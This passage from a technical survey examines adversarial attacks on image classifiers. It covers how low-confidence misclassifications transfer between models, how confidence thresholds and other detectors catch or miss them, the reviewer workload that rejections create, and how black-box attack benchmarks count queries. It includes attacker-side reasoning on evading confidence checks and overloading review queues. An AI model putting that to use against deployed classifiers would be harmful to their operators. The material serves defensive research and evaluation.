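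The same approximation should hold for any smooth objective. For an attacker who wants to raise entropy, θ would be the angle between the two models' entropy gradients. Demontis and colleagues measured the alignment of the loss gradients, but good alignment there does not guarantee that the entropy gradients also align well.

### Low confidence with very large logits

*How the Softmax Output is Misleading* shows that softmax confidence can overstate or understate an adversarial image's strength. The advice to seek confident errors treats confidence as a measure of that strength.

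One experiment starts with a photograph that ResNet-50 labels "arctic fox" with 0.99 confidence. The network labels three altered versions "radio" with a confidence of 1, but their "radio" logits are about 100, 500 and 4,000. The highest logit it produced for any unaltered ImageNet validation image was about 52. Confidence stops changing once it has rounded to 1, even as the attack continues.

The other experiment raises the logits of two wrong classes together. At each step, the attack adds the gradients of both logits and gives more weight to the lower one. Both logits grow far beyond the rest, but each class limits the other's share of the probability, so confidence stays between 0.5 and 1. The attack looks weak if one checks only the confidence, even though the true class's logit is far below both.

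The researchers took 2,500 ImageNet pictures that AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all labelled correctly. They attacked each network for more than 500 steps and checked after every step whether the image also fooled the other two. In the two-class attack on VGG-16, confidence on VGG-16 stayed at about 0.6 while the share of images that fooled ResNet-50 kept rising. In the one-class attack, confidence reached 1 almost immediately and stayed there while transfer rose. Confidence on the attacked network was therefore a poor predictor of transfer in both attacks.

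The success rates are not very informative. The attack had no perturbation limit beyond keeping pixel values valid. For each pair of models, the researchers also discarded the 200 to 500 images that never transferred, so the remaining 2,000 or so reached 100% by construction. The highest logit was a better guide than confidence but still unreliable, because it fell when the attack targeted several classes.

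The classifier assigns nearly all the probability to two classes, so these images are not low-confidence misclassifications in the full sense. But the researchers point out that the method extends to more than two classes, which would lower confidence further.

That extension removes the apparent conflict between low confidence and a large margin over the true class. With ten classes, an attacker could raise all nine wrong logits equally far above the true one. As the margin grew, confidence would approach 1/9 and entropy would approach log 9, or 2.20, which is 95% of the maximum. In principle, an image can leave the classifier as unsure as it is in a low-confidence misclassification, with a margin as large as in a confident error.

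Very large logits would make the low confidence less likely to transfer, though. If two wrong classes both have logits of 100 on the substitute, but 100 and 95 on the target, the target is still wrong, but with a confidence of 0.99. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* reports confidence only on the model under attack, so its results do not show how often this happened.

### Whether nearby wrong classes help

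The ten-class example is arithmetic rather than an experiment, but it suggests that spreading the probability could affect transfer even when the logits are small.

The confident error has a margin of 3.86, the boundary example 0.06 and the low-confidence misclassification 0.55. Suppose the target's logits are the same as the substitute's except that the true class is 0.3 higher. The confident error barely changes, but the boundary example's margin falls to −0.24 and its label becomes correct. The low-confidence misclassification stays wrong, with a margin of 0.25 and a confidence of 0.18.

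A larger shift can make the other eight classes matter, because the target is right only if the true class outscores every wrong class, not just the one that scored highest on the substitute. These eight classes hardly matter in the boundary example, where they are about six logits behind, but in the low-confidence misclassification they are only 0.23 behind the true class, so any of them could overtake it.

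Suppose each of the target's ten logits differs from the substitute's by an independent, normally distributed amount with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the resulting chances in per cent. The last column also adds 1 to the target's true-class logit, since a perturbation made for the substitute usually harms another model less. The third row is an extra case with the same margin as the low-confidence misclassification but only two classes in contention.

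| Output on the substitute | Same wrong label | Any wrong label | Any wrong label, true class 1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident error | 99.6 | 99.7 | 97.8 |
| Boundary example (0.51 against 0.48) | 51.7 | 51.7 | 25.3 |
| Two-way error (0.63 against 0.36) | 65.0 | 65.0 | 37.4 |
| Low-confidence misclassification | 26.4 | 88.5 | 63.2 |

Widening the margin from 0.06 to 0.55 raises the chance of any wrong label from 52% to 65%. Adding eight more competing wrong classes raises it to 88%, but cuts the chance of the *same* wrong label from 65% to 26%. Spreading probability over more classes should therefore help untargeted transfer and hurt targeted transfer. The image is still less likely to transfer than a confident error, so an attacker who cares only about the label has no reason to spread the probability.

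Confidence should stay low even when the models disagree moderately. If each of the target's logits is within 0.5 of the substitute's, the target's confidence on the low-confidence misclassification cannot exceed 0.39. If each is within 1, the target's confidence cannot exceed 0.63.

The calculation assumes that models disagree independently on each class, which real models don't. If one network scores a cat breed slightly higher than another network does, it will probably score several other cat breeds higher too. The calculation also takes the logits as given, although an attacker may need a larger perturbation to flatten the output than to cross one boundary.

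An experiment could test the argument by attacking the same pictures on the same substitute in two ways, with equal perturbation budgets and equal margins. One attack would raise a single wrong class above the true class, and the other would bring as many wrong classes as possible close to the top. The researchers would compare all three kinds of transfer and report the target's entropy and its confidence on clean pictures. They would need several substitutes, because *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) found that transfer differed noticeably between two substitutes with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights.

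### The nearest existing test

*Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to such a comparison. Its loss, relative cross-entropy, lowers the true class's logit and raises all the others equally. Since only the gaps between logits matter, this has the same effect as lowering the true class's logit alone, which spreads probability most widely in the class-drift calculation. The margin loss instead raises only the logit of the leading wrong class.

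They attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet-type pictures with an L-infinity limit of 16/255 and tested the resulting images on five other convolutional networks. The table shows the results of their stronger attack on three of those networks. Each cell gives the percentage of wrong labels and, in brackets, the average rank of the true class among the 1,000 classes.

| Loss | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
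|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 98.1 (78) | 97.4 (77) | 76.8 (39) |
| Cross-entropy | 99.3 (221) | 98.4 (214) | 82.4 (90) |
| Relative cross-entropy | 99.2 (483) | 98.5 (431) | 83.0 (142) |

The new loss pushed the true class much further down the ranking than the margin loss did, and on Inception v3 it also produced 6.2 percentage points more wrong labels. That fits the argument that the true class has more trouble recovering when many wrong classes rank above it. However, the new loss produced about as many wrong labels as ordinary cross-entropy. The first two networks left almost no room for improvement, but even with a weaker attack that left more room, the gain over cross-entropy was at most 2.5 points on any of the five networks.

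For targeted transfer, Zhang and colleagues reversed the loss so that it raised one chosen class and lowered all the others equally. DenseNet-121 classified 70.2% of the images as the chosen class, up from 38.2% with cross-entropy, and VGG-16 classified 59.8% that way, up from 26.5%. A large lead over every other class therefore seems to help the same wrong label carry over, as expected from the arithmetic. Part of the gain may instead come from avoiding cross-entropy's gradient, which fades as the chosen class approaches a probability of 1.

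Neither version shows whether the outputs were flat, because the true class could rank 483rd with the top wrong class at a probability of either 0.99 or 0.05.

When an adversarial image fools another model, the wrong label is also usually a class that resembles the original picture. Ozbulak and colleagues collected 289,244 such cases, starting from 19,025 pictures that all seven of their networks labelled correctly. In about 71% of the cases, the wrong label was already among the top five for the clean picture. About 85% of the images made from dog pictures were labelled as another breed, although ImageNet's 130 dog classes make up only 13% of the total. An attacker who wants a flat output on an unknown model would therefore probably do better to spread the probability over classes that resemble the picture than over all 1,000. An equal split among just the 129 wrong breeds would still have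 an entropy of 4.86.

### What governs transfer between current models

Transfer still depends heavily on architecture. Wang and colleagues ran a standard momentum-based attack on ResNet-50 with a limit of 16/255. The attack changed the label of 99.9% of the images on ResNet-50 itself, 57.9% on VGG-16, which is also a convolutional network, and only 14.5% on a vision transformer. *NAT* (2025) reports a similar gap. Its attack, built on VGG-16, averaged 84.0% on 16 convolutional models and 25.0% on seven transformers. Letting the attacker try up to 40 perturbations on each transformer raised the transformer average to 53.5%. Attacks can transfer much more easily within one family of architectures. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports rates of 91.1% to 93.4% between vision transformers and 72% to 82.4% between convolutional networks.

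All these figures measure how often the label is wrong. If most of one architecture's wrong labels become correct on another, the two probably also divide the remaining probability differently, but that needs to be measured separately.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially trained substitutes give better transfer than ordinary ones, both within and between convolutional networks and transformers. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no clear relationship between a substitute's robustness and the transfer it gives. But the second study compared only CIFAR-10 models that already had a defence, with one model from each tenth of the robustness ranking. Adversarial training may well improve transfer even if further robustness adds little. The correlations in the second study ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and with so few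 models they can't rule out a moderate effect.

Adversarially trained models would be sensible substitutes for testing low-confidence transfer, because Ledda and colleagues have shown that small perturbations can flatten the output probabilities of some of these models.

Using several substitutes at once also helps. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, compare an image's expected loss over all the models the attacker might face with the highest expected loss possible within the budget. For a squared-error loss, they prove that the shortfall equals

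best possible loss − loss of the average prediction − variance of the predictions

so an attacker does better when the average prediction is badly wrong and when the models disagree about the image. The two aims conflict, because models that are all badly wrong in the same way have little variance. Their theory and tests on 54 models support using more substitutes, making them more diverse, and making them simpler if they overfit.

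Disagreement among the substitutes could mislead an attacker who is aiming for low confidence, because their average output can look flat even when each model is confident. To make a single unknown target unsure, the attacker should raise the average of the substitutes' entropies, not the entropy of their average output.

### How much the attacker already knows

Most transfer experiments give the attacker a substitute model with the same training data and list of classes as the target. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) argue that this breaks the black-box assumption and measure how much this overlap matters.

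They collected about two million pictures from online services such as Flickr and trained their own substitutes on small subsets of classes. Against these substitutes they trained a generator, a network that turns random noise into perturbations meant to work on any picture. They then tested the perturbations on standard ImageNet networks. For comparison, they repeated the attack with substitutes that shared the targets' training data and all 1,000 classes. These are the average falls in the targets' accuracy, in percentage points:

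| Substitutes | Separate data, about 25 classes | Same data, same 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, DenseNet and ResNet-18 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet and two VGGs | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet and two ResNets | 58.1 | 71.9 |

Shared knowledge thus added 4 to 14 points. With a single two-class substitute and no shared data, accuracy fell by only 20.5 points. The quality of the substitutes may explain some of the difference, since the home-made ones were trained on only about 1,000 images per class. The tests also used only six image classes and perturbations that were not tailored to each image, so the gap may differ in size for other attacks.

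The class list probably matters even more to an attacker who wants low confidence. An attacker who wants only a wrong label can succeed without knowing the target's other classes, but entropy depends on all of them. A substitute with 25 classes can split its probability evenly among them, giving an entropy of 3.22, while a 1,000-class target could put nearly all its probability on a class the substitute lacks.

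## Detection tests: confidence thresholds and other detectors

An operator who cannot prevent low-confidence misclassifications may still catch them before anyone acts on the label. A confidence threshold needs the least extra computation, because the classifier has already computed the confidence. Researchers have also built detectors that examine a network's hidden activations, its logits or its response to small changes in the image, but they have tested these mostly on confident errors and examples near the decision boundary.

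### Setting the threshold

An operator can set the threshold θ by deciding what share of clean pictures they are willing to reject, running the classifier on held-out clean pictures, and placing θ so that this share has confidence below it. With 10,000 pictures and a tolerance of 4%, θ is the confidence of the 401st least confident picture. The rejection rate on new clean pictures will then typically be within about 0.2 percentage points of 4%, or within about 0.9 points if only 500 pictures were held out. This procedure needs no labels, unlike Geifman and El-Yaniv's, which chooses θ to limit the error rate.

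The same tolerance leads to different thresholds on different classifiers. If a network gives nearly all clean pictures a confidence of 0.99, θ can be far above 0.5, but a network with flatter outputs needs a lower θ to stay within the tolerance.

A detector can use a score other than confidence. *SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) divides the second-highest class probability by the highest and rejects the picture if the ratio is too high. The limit is 0.5 on ImageNet and 0.25 on CIFAR-10, where the top class must therefore be at least four times as probable as the second. These limits rejected 11.0% of clean pictures on ImageNet and 7.2% on CIFAR-10.

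The table applies three such rules to the ten-class example. The last row adds a case in which a wrong class has a probability of 0.31 and the other nine classes share the rest equally. The entropy limit of 1 is only for illustration.

| Output | Confidence (at least 0.5) | Runner-up ratio (at most 0.25) | Entropy (at most 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident error | 0.95, accept | 0.02, accept | 0.29, accept |
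| Boundary example | 0.51, accept | 0.94, reject | 0.76, accept |
| Low-confidence misclassification | 0.19, reject | 0.58, reject | 2.26, reject |
| Clear leader, flat remainder | 0.31, reject | 0.247, accept | 2.14, reject |

The ratio catches the boundary example, which the other two rules miss, but it accepts a very flat output as long as one class stands out. This weakness grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes and a limit of 0.5, a wrong class with a probability of only 0.002 would pass if the other 999 shared the rest equally. An operator who wants to reject flat outputs therefore needs a limit on confidence or entropy as well.

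### Early detectors

The idea that low confidence can reveal an attack is about as old as the detection literature. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) notes that confidence on clean images is usually above 50% on many tasks. An attack that stops when its wrong class reaches about 50% is therefore often easy to detect.

An attacker who knows this can aim for a normal-looking output instead. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested how much this hinders the attack on CIFAR-10, measuring normality by the output's divergence from uniform. Without this constraint, the attack always succeeded, with an average L2 change of 0.43. When the divergence had to stay within one standard deviation of the clean average, the change rose to 1.38 and the success rate fell to 83%. The effect did not grow steadily as the limit tightened. Half a standard deviation gave a change of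 1.08 with 63% success, and a quarter gave 2.82 with 70%.

Their main detector examines the picture itself and does not use the classifier's output. It breaks the picture down into principal components, which are patterns ordered by how much they vary across ordinary pictures, and checks whether the least important ones vary unusually strongly. The detector's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 1.00 against a single large gradient step and between 0.92 and 1.00 against repeated small steps. AUC is the chance that a random attacked picture scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. However, the test included only adversarial pictures whose wrong class had a probability above 50%, so a confidence threshold of 50% would have rejected none of them.

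SafetyNet looks for unusual activation patterns inside the network. It rounds each output of a late layer to one of a few levels and compares the resulting code with stored codes from clean and attacked pictures. The rounding leaves an attacker with almost no gradient to follow. Lu and colleagues found that confident errors had more abnormal codes and were easier to detect. Low-confidence errors often went undetected, such as those produced by DeepFool, an attack that finds the nearest class boundary and stops just across it.

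They therefore added the ratio rule, then attacked the classifier and the detector together. The table shows the percentage of adversarial images that were both misclassified and undetected.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, detector alone | CIFAR-10, with ratio rule | ImageNet, detector alone | ImageNet, with ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels changed (L0) | 19.7 | 9.9 | 25.2 | 23.2 |
| Small total change (L2) | 18.7 | 7.3 | 26.4 | 15.1 |
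| One gradient step | 6.9 | 3.4 | 13.0 | 8.3 |
| DeepFool | 22.0 | 8.3 | 45.3 | 2.3 |

Of the four attacks, DeepFool was the best at evading the ImageNet detector and the worst at evading the ratio rule, which rejected 95.5% of its pictures. Average confidence on those pictures was 0.44 and the average ratio was 0.77. That suggests the runner-up class got about 0.34, leaving roughly 0.2 for the other 998 classes, so the classifier's confidence was somewhat spread out but far from uniform. The ratio rule hardly helped against the L0 attack on ImageNet, where average confidence was 0.77.

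*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared detectors at several levels of confidence. Its method blanks out one pixel at a time and records how much the probability of the predicted class falls. These effects vary more from pixel to pixel on an adversarial image near the decision boundary than on a clean one. To catch confident errors as well, ML-LOO repeats the measurement for neurons in the middle layers and trains a simple classifier on the results.

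The researchers attacked CIFAR-10 images with Carlini and Wagner's method, which has a setting for how far the wrong class must lead. They used a setting of 0 for the low-confidence images and 50 for the high-confidence ones. "Low confidence" here therefore means close to the decision boundary. The table shows the AUC for ML-LOO and three earlier detectors. For the first column, the researchers trained and tested the detectors on the same standard version of the attack. For the other three columns, they trained the detectors on a mixture of settings from 1 to 29.

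| Detector | Standard attack | Low confidence | Mixed | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature density and model uncertainty | 0.623 | 0.623 | 0.620 | 0.829 |
| Local dimensionality | 0.990 | 0.445 | 0.649 | 0.816 |
| Distance from class averages | 0.962 | 0.641 | 0.640 | 0.966 |
| ML-LOO | 0.995 | 0.711 | 0.840 | 0.988 |

After training on the mixture, all four detectors did much worse on low-confidence errors than on high-confidence ones. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, ML-LOO caught 97% of the high-confidence errors but only 34% of the low-confidence ones. The local-dimensionality detector did slightly worse than guessing.

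The first column suggests that low-confidence errors are not inherently hard to detect. One detector's results are identical in the two columns, including its detection rates at three false-alarm rates, so the standard attack probably used the same low-confidence setting. If so, the local-dimensionality detector can find boundary examples almost perfectly when trained on them, but loses that ability when trained on a mixture. Yang and colleagues also found that detectors trained on the standard attack worked well on DeepFool and the Boundary Attack, which also produce examples close to the boundary. None of these tests included flat outputs, so a detector trained on boundary examples might still fail on them.

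Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, went after the other extreme, attacks that keep optimising long after confidence has reached 1. For each class, they take the top logits of correctly classified training pictures and set a ceiling at

Q₃ + k · (Q₃ − Q₁)

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the values below which a quarter and three quarters of those logits fall. If the quartiles are 15 and 20 and k is 4, the ceiling is 40. With k at 3, the ceilings flagged at most 0.07% of clean pictures, and values of k between 2.2 and 4.9, depending on the model, flagged none at all.

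Ozbulak and colleagues report that the method covers 26% of the "adversarial space" on MNIST digits, 68% on CIFAR-10 and 75% to 89% on ImageNet. This space is the range from zero to the highest logit any attack reached, and coverage is the share of it above the ceiling. Coverage is therefore different from the detection rate. If an attack can reach 200 and the ceiling is 40, coverage is 80% even if every attacker stops at 39. Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can limit the logits, and they recommend the ceiling only as a first check that takes little compute.

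The results of these four studies are compatible. As an attack pushes a picture deeper into a wrong class, confidence rises and a threshold on it stops working, but the activations become more unusual and the logits eventually exceed the ceiling. An attack that stops early leaves confidence low, activations less unusual and logits small, so a confidence threshold should catch it easily, but a logit ceiling will miss it. Both checks can catch an attack that raises several wrong logits together, because its confidence is low and its logits are far above any clean picture's.

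### Newer detectors

*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* reports that most adversarial examples are confident errors, and bases its defence, REAL, on that finding. Of the seven attacks it compared, weaker ones such as DeepFool left higher entropy, but none was designed to raise it. REAL repairs suspicious images instead of rejecting them. It leaves an image unchanged if the prediction's entropy is below the average for clean images and the model also does well on an auxiliary task, such as giving the same prediction after the image is rotated. Otherwise, REAL first alters the image to raise the entropy, which should move a confident error back towards the decision boundary, and then to lower it, which should move the image into the correct class.

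On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, adding REAL to an existing repair method raised accuracy on DeepFool images from 74.8% to 82.0% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 84.1% to 78.8%. With a larger network, adding REAL lowered accuracy on DeepFool images from 60.6% to 59.9%. Accuracy here is the share of images labelled correctly after the repair, regardless of the classifier's confidence.

REAL's weighting could make a low-confidence misclassification worse. The weight on raising entropy is proportional to (1 − V)², where V is the entropy divided by its maximum, and the weight on lowering it is proportional to V². In the ten-class example, the weight on raising entropy is 0.76 for the confident error but 0.0003 for the low-confidence one. REAL would therefore almost skip that step for the low-confidence error and go on to lower the entropy with a weight of about 0.97. Lowering entropy tends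 to favour the class that is already ahead, which here is the wrong one. Unless the auxiliary task moved the image back towards the correct class, the repair would raise confidence in the wrong class enough to pass a confidence threshold.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a small dark square across the picture, run the classifier at each position, and average the entropies of its predictions. Clean pictures usually keep their label and confidence when a small part is hidden, while many adversarial ones do not. The detector flags the picture if the average exceeds a threshold, 0.1 bits by default.

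The table shows results for a 7 × 7 square and a ResNet-18 with 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column follows from the published precision and recall, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Accuracy of detector | Attacked pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA (changes a few pixels) | 96.0 | 97 | 5 |
| DeepFool | 90.0 | 95 | 15 |
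| Pixle (black-box, rearranges pixels) | 89.0 | 96 | 18 |
| PGD | 76.0 | 75 | 23 |
| One-pixel attack (black-box) | 73.5 | 77 | 30 |
| BIM | 62.5 | 81 | 56 |

Li and colleagues chose the best threshold for each attack, which an operator who does not know the attack cannot do. Even with these thresholds, the detector flagged more than half of the clean pictures while catching 81% of the BIM ones. It also depends on an accurate classifier. On a ResNet-18 with 80.8% accuracy, the detector's accuracy was between 52% and 78%, because clean pictures also had higher entropy.

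None of the attacks in this test aimed for high entropy. The detector would probably catch high-entropy errors easily, since the low-confidence misclassification has an entropy of 3.27 bits on the whole picture, more than 30 times the default threshold. But an operator could detect that by running the classifier once, without the sliding square. The square is useful mainly for errors that look confident until it covers part of the picture.

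*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests batches of pictures instead of single ones. It compares each batch with a set of trusted clean pictures, using features from the network's second-to-last layer. One statistic measures how widely the features spread across the batch, and another measures how each picture's features shift when USAD adds random noise to it. USAD combines the two, then reshuffles the clean and incoming pictures many times to estimate how large a difference would arise by chance. It sets its threshold so that a clean batch triggers an alarm at most 5% of the time.

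With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and PGD limited to 4/255, USAD detected every batch of ten adversarial images, while an earlier batch test detected 29%. An attacker who knew the statistics and tried to keep them normal lowered USAD's detection rate to 82% for batches of ten, but the rate was nearly 100% for batches of 20. Attacks are harder to detect when a batch also contains clean images. Among batches of 50, USAD detected 90% of those with 20 adversarial images and 35% of those with ten. The statistic for feature spread alone detected 78% of the batches with ten.

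The main tests of USAD used attacks that seek wrong labels, so they do not show how it would respond to flat outputs. Its spread statistic reacts to features that are too scattered or too tightly packed, so it might detect many attacked pictures falling in the same uncertain region between classes. However, an alarm would not identify which pictures to reject, and Zhou and colleagues note that harmless changes in the incoming pictures can also trigger an alarm.

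### Training a classifier to be unsure under attack

Some defences try to make thresholding more effective by changing how the classifier responds to attacks. Stutz, Hein and Schiele proposed one such defence, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, in 2020. During training, an attack searches for changes to the picture that make the classifier as confident as possible in a wrong class. The classifier learns to respond with a blend of the correct label and the uniform distribution. The blend becomes more uniform as the change grows, until all classes are equally probable at the perturbation limit. In use, a threshold rejects low-confidence answers. The method is intended to keep confidence low even under larger or different perturbations than those seen in training.

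This defence gives attackers who seek low confidence much of what they want. If the classifier learned the uniform target perfectly, any perturbation at the limit would make it equally confident in every class. With ten classes and ties broken at random, the label would then be wrong 90% of the time. The defender counts this as a success because the system rejects the picture, but so would an attacker whose goal is to cause rejections.

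In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) set a more demanding goal. They want the classifier to keep accepting attacked pictures that it still labels correctly and to become unsure only about those it gets wrong. In selective classification terms, they minimise selective risk on attacked pictures while keeping coverage of those pictures above a set level.

Accuracy under attack does not measure selective risk, the share of a classifier's given answers that are wrong. Suppose two classifiers each face 1,000 attacked pictures and answer only the 600 they are surest about, for a coverage of 60%. One labels 600 of the 1,000 correctly and is less sure of every error than of any correct answer, so its selective risk is zero. The other labels 650 correctly, but its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so its selective risk is about 35%. The second is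 more accurate but much more dangerous to rely on. Sournac and colleagues compared many forms of adversarial training and found several that improved accuracy under attack but worsened the ranking of uncertain answers.

The paper's own method, EV-AT, replaces the softmax output with a non-negative "evidence" score eₖ for each class. The class's probability is αₖ/S, where αₖ = eₖ + 1 and S is the sum of αₖ over all classes. With ten classes and no evidence for any of them, each has a probability of 0.1. If one class then gets 90 units of evidence, its probability rises to 0.91 and the others fall to 0.01 each. EV-AT rejects a picture when the entropy of these probabilities is above a threshold.

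During training, an attack searches for the perturbation that most changes the logarithms of the αₖ, and the network learns to reduce that change while also learning the correct labels from clean pictures. Sournac and colleagues prove that if no logarithm changes by more than ρ, no class probability can change by more than a factor of e^(2ρ). The ratio between two class probabilities has the same limit, so if the true class starts at 0.90 and the runner-up at 0.05, a ratio of 18, the label cannot change unless ρ reaches about 1.45.

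EV-AT's training attack is closer to an attack on confidence than the one used in ordinary adversarial training, because flattening the output also changes the evidence. The evaluation under attack used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that seek wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, averaged over clean and attacked pictures, EV-AT achieved a better combination of accuracy and area under a risk-coverage curve than earlier methods. This is good evidence that its uncertainty estimates help filter out ordinary adversarial errors, but it does not show how much coverage an attacker could destroy by aiming for high entropy.

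### What rejection costs

Rejecting every low-confidence misclassification would keep wrong labels from causing harm directly, but attacks would then create more work for the people who review rejected pictures. Suppose a system receives 10,000 pictures and normally rejects 4% of them, or 400. An attacker alters 1,000 pictures, and 90% of those fall below the confidence threshold. The system now rejects those 900 plus 4% of the other 9,000 (360), a total of 1,260. If a reviewer needs two minutes per picture, the workload rises from about 13 hours to 42.

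Reviewing the 900 pictures prevents 900 errors if they are low-confidence misclassifications, but prevents none if they come from an underconfidence attack, because the classifier's labels were already correct. The reviewers cannot tell which attack was used until they have looked at the pictures.

The situation is worse if the reviewers can check only 400 pictures. If they start with those the classifier is least confident about, and it is less confident about attacked pictures than clean ones, all 400 would be attacked pictures. The other 500 attacked pictures and all 360 difficult clean ones would have to wait or go through unchecked. Lowering the threshold would shorten the queue, but the system would then act on some of the answers the threshold was meant to stop.

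Attacks on this scale are easy to notice. Among 1,000 pictures, the system would normally reject about 40, give or take six, but under this attack it would reject about 126. Counting the rejections in each batch is a simple way to detect such an attack, though a new camera or bad weather could cause a similar jump. An attacker who alters only ten pictures in 10,000 adds about nine rejections, well within normal variation, but this takes up only 18 minutes of the reviewers' time.

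Thresholds also don't catch wrong answers given with high confidence. ACE, for example, can make a classifier more confident in its existing errors than in its correct answers. An operator who raises θ in response will reject many correct answers before rejecting the errors.

### Altering the returned scores

A service can also disrupt the attacker's search by altering the scores it returns. In 2022, Aithal and Li proposed Boundary Defense, which adds random noise to the logits whenever confidence is below 0.3. They reasoned that query attacks have to pass through regions of low confidence, while most clean images get higher confidence.

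In the ten-class example, the noise would affect the low-confidence misclassification but not the boundary example, whose confidence is 0.51. An attacker who wants a flat output therefore has to finish the search using noisy query results, while one who needs only a tie between two classes may never receive any.

The noise hides some quantities better than others. If it has a standard deviation of 0.1 on each logit, the margin varies by about 0.14 from reply to reply, so the attacker has trouble telling whether the latest small step helped. In the low-confidence misclassification, entropy varies by only about 0.012 nats, so the attacker can still see that the output is nearly flat. Averaging 100 replies to the same picture would cut both variations to a tenth if the service draws new noise each time, but it would take 100 times as many queries.

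Adding new noise to every reply also leaks information. If the scores for one picture change between identical queries, the attacker learns that the classifier's confidence is below 0.3. Even an attacker who sees only labels could benefit. If the wrong class led the true class by 0.06 in a flat output, the true class would overtake it in about a third of the replies. The attacker would learn from the changing label that confidence is low and that at least two classes are nearly tied, which a label-only service otherwise hides.

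Other defences rescale the logits before converting them into the returned probabilities. If the logits are multiplied by ten, the boundary example appears to have an entropy of 0.65 and the low-confidence misclassification only 0.06, so an attacker searching for high entropy would prefer the boundary example. An attacker who can work out a constant scale can undo it by dividing the logarithms of the returned probabilities by ten and applying softmax again. A scale that changes with each query is harder to undo. The operator has to apply the threshold to the original confidence, because the misclassification's rescaled confidence of 0.99 would pass.

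Gradient confusion, a defence from 2026, also targets attacks that compare returned scores. How much such a defence hinders a search for low-confidence misclassifications depends on which comparisons it distorts. If it distorts only comparisons of the margin, changing the label becomes harder, but the attacker can still use entropy to flatten the output afterwards. Obadinma and colleagues found that altered scores can obstruct attacks on confidence when the label stays fixed. An attacker who prepares the image on a substitute model avoids all these defences, because that attack needs no scores from the target.

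## Benchmarks: what comparisons of black-box attacks measure and leave out

Comparisons of black-box attacks usually rank them by how often they change a label and how many queries they need. They rarely record how confident the classifier is in its wrong answers, which affects whether a confidence threshold stops the attack. An attack that produces boundary examples can therefore get the same score as one that produces low-confidence misclassifications.

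### How researchers build a comparison

A comparison starts with a set of pictures, usually ones that the target model labels correctly, so that any wrong label comes from the attack. The researchers choose the target models, a perturbation budget and a query limit, often 10,000 queries per picture. Each attack runs on each picture until the model mislabels it or the attack reaches the limit. The success rate is the share of pictures that end with a wrong label, and the usual measure of efficiency is the mean or median number of queries.

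When an attack fails, there is no count of the queries it needed to succeed. Researchers either leave the failed run out of the average or count it as if it had succeeded at the query limit, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two attacks each try the same 100 pictures with a limit of 10,000 queries. Both succeed on the same 60 easy pictures with 200 queries each. Attack A fails on the other 40, while attack B succeeds on 35 of them with 3,000 queries each. Attack A has the lower average if failures are left out (200 queries against about 1,232), but attack B does if failures are counted at the limit (1,670 against 4,120).

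| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 95% |
| Mean queries, successes only | 200 | 1,232 |
| Median queries, successes only | 200 | 200 |
| Mean queries, failures counted at the limit | 4,120 | 1,670 |
| Total queries per success | 6,867 | 1,758 |

Attack B matches A on every picture A solves and solves 35 more, but the average over successes makes it look six times slower. The median shows no difference between the two attacks.

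Averaging queries over successful runs only can make a stronger attack look slower. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) reports averages of this kind. With an L-infinity limit of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, one optimiser changed 28.6% of labels with a mean count of 1.0. With a penalty for large perturbations added to its objective, it changed 59.7% of labels with a mean of 14.9. The better version looks 15 times slower because it also succeeded on pictures where the other version failed. Each round tests 500 perturbations, so a mean of exactly 1.0 suggests that the figures count rounds, not single queries. With the limit at 0.01, the version without the penalty still had a mean of 1.0, although it succeeded on only 2.6% of pictures.

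### How new attacks report their results

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) compares its attack, RIBA, with SimBA and Square Attack. For each picture, RIBA trains a small network between queries to predict the margin that a perturbation will produce, and uses those predictions to improve its next attempt. The published averages leave out failed attacks. The last column below includes them, counting each as 10,000 queries, the limit.

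| Target | Attack | Success | Median queries | Mean, successes only | Mean, failures at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SimBA | 99.8% | 116 | 233 | 252 |
| | Square Attack | 100% | 67 | 147 | 147 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 50 | 107 | 107 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,021 | 1,567 | 2,849 |
| | Square Attack | 99.6% | 31 | 221 | 260 |
| | RIBA | 99.2% | 66 | 239 | 317 |
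| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | SimBA | 80.4% | 690 | 1,154 | 2,888 |
| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 102 | 204 | 214 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 79 | 311 | 311 |

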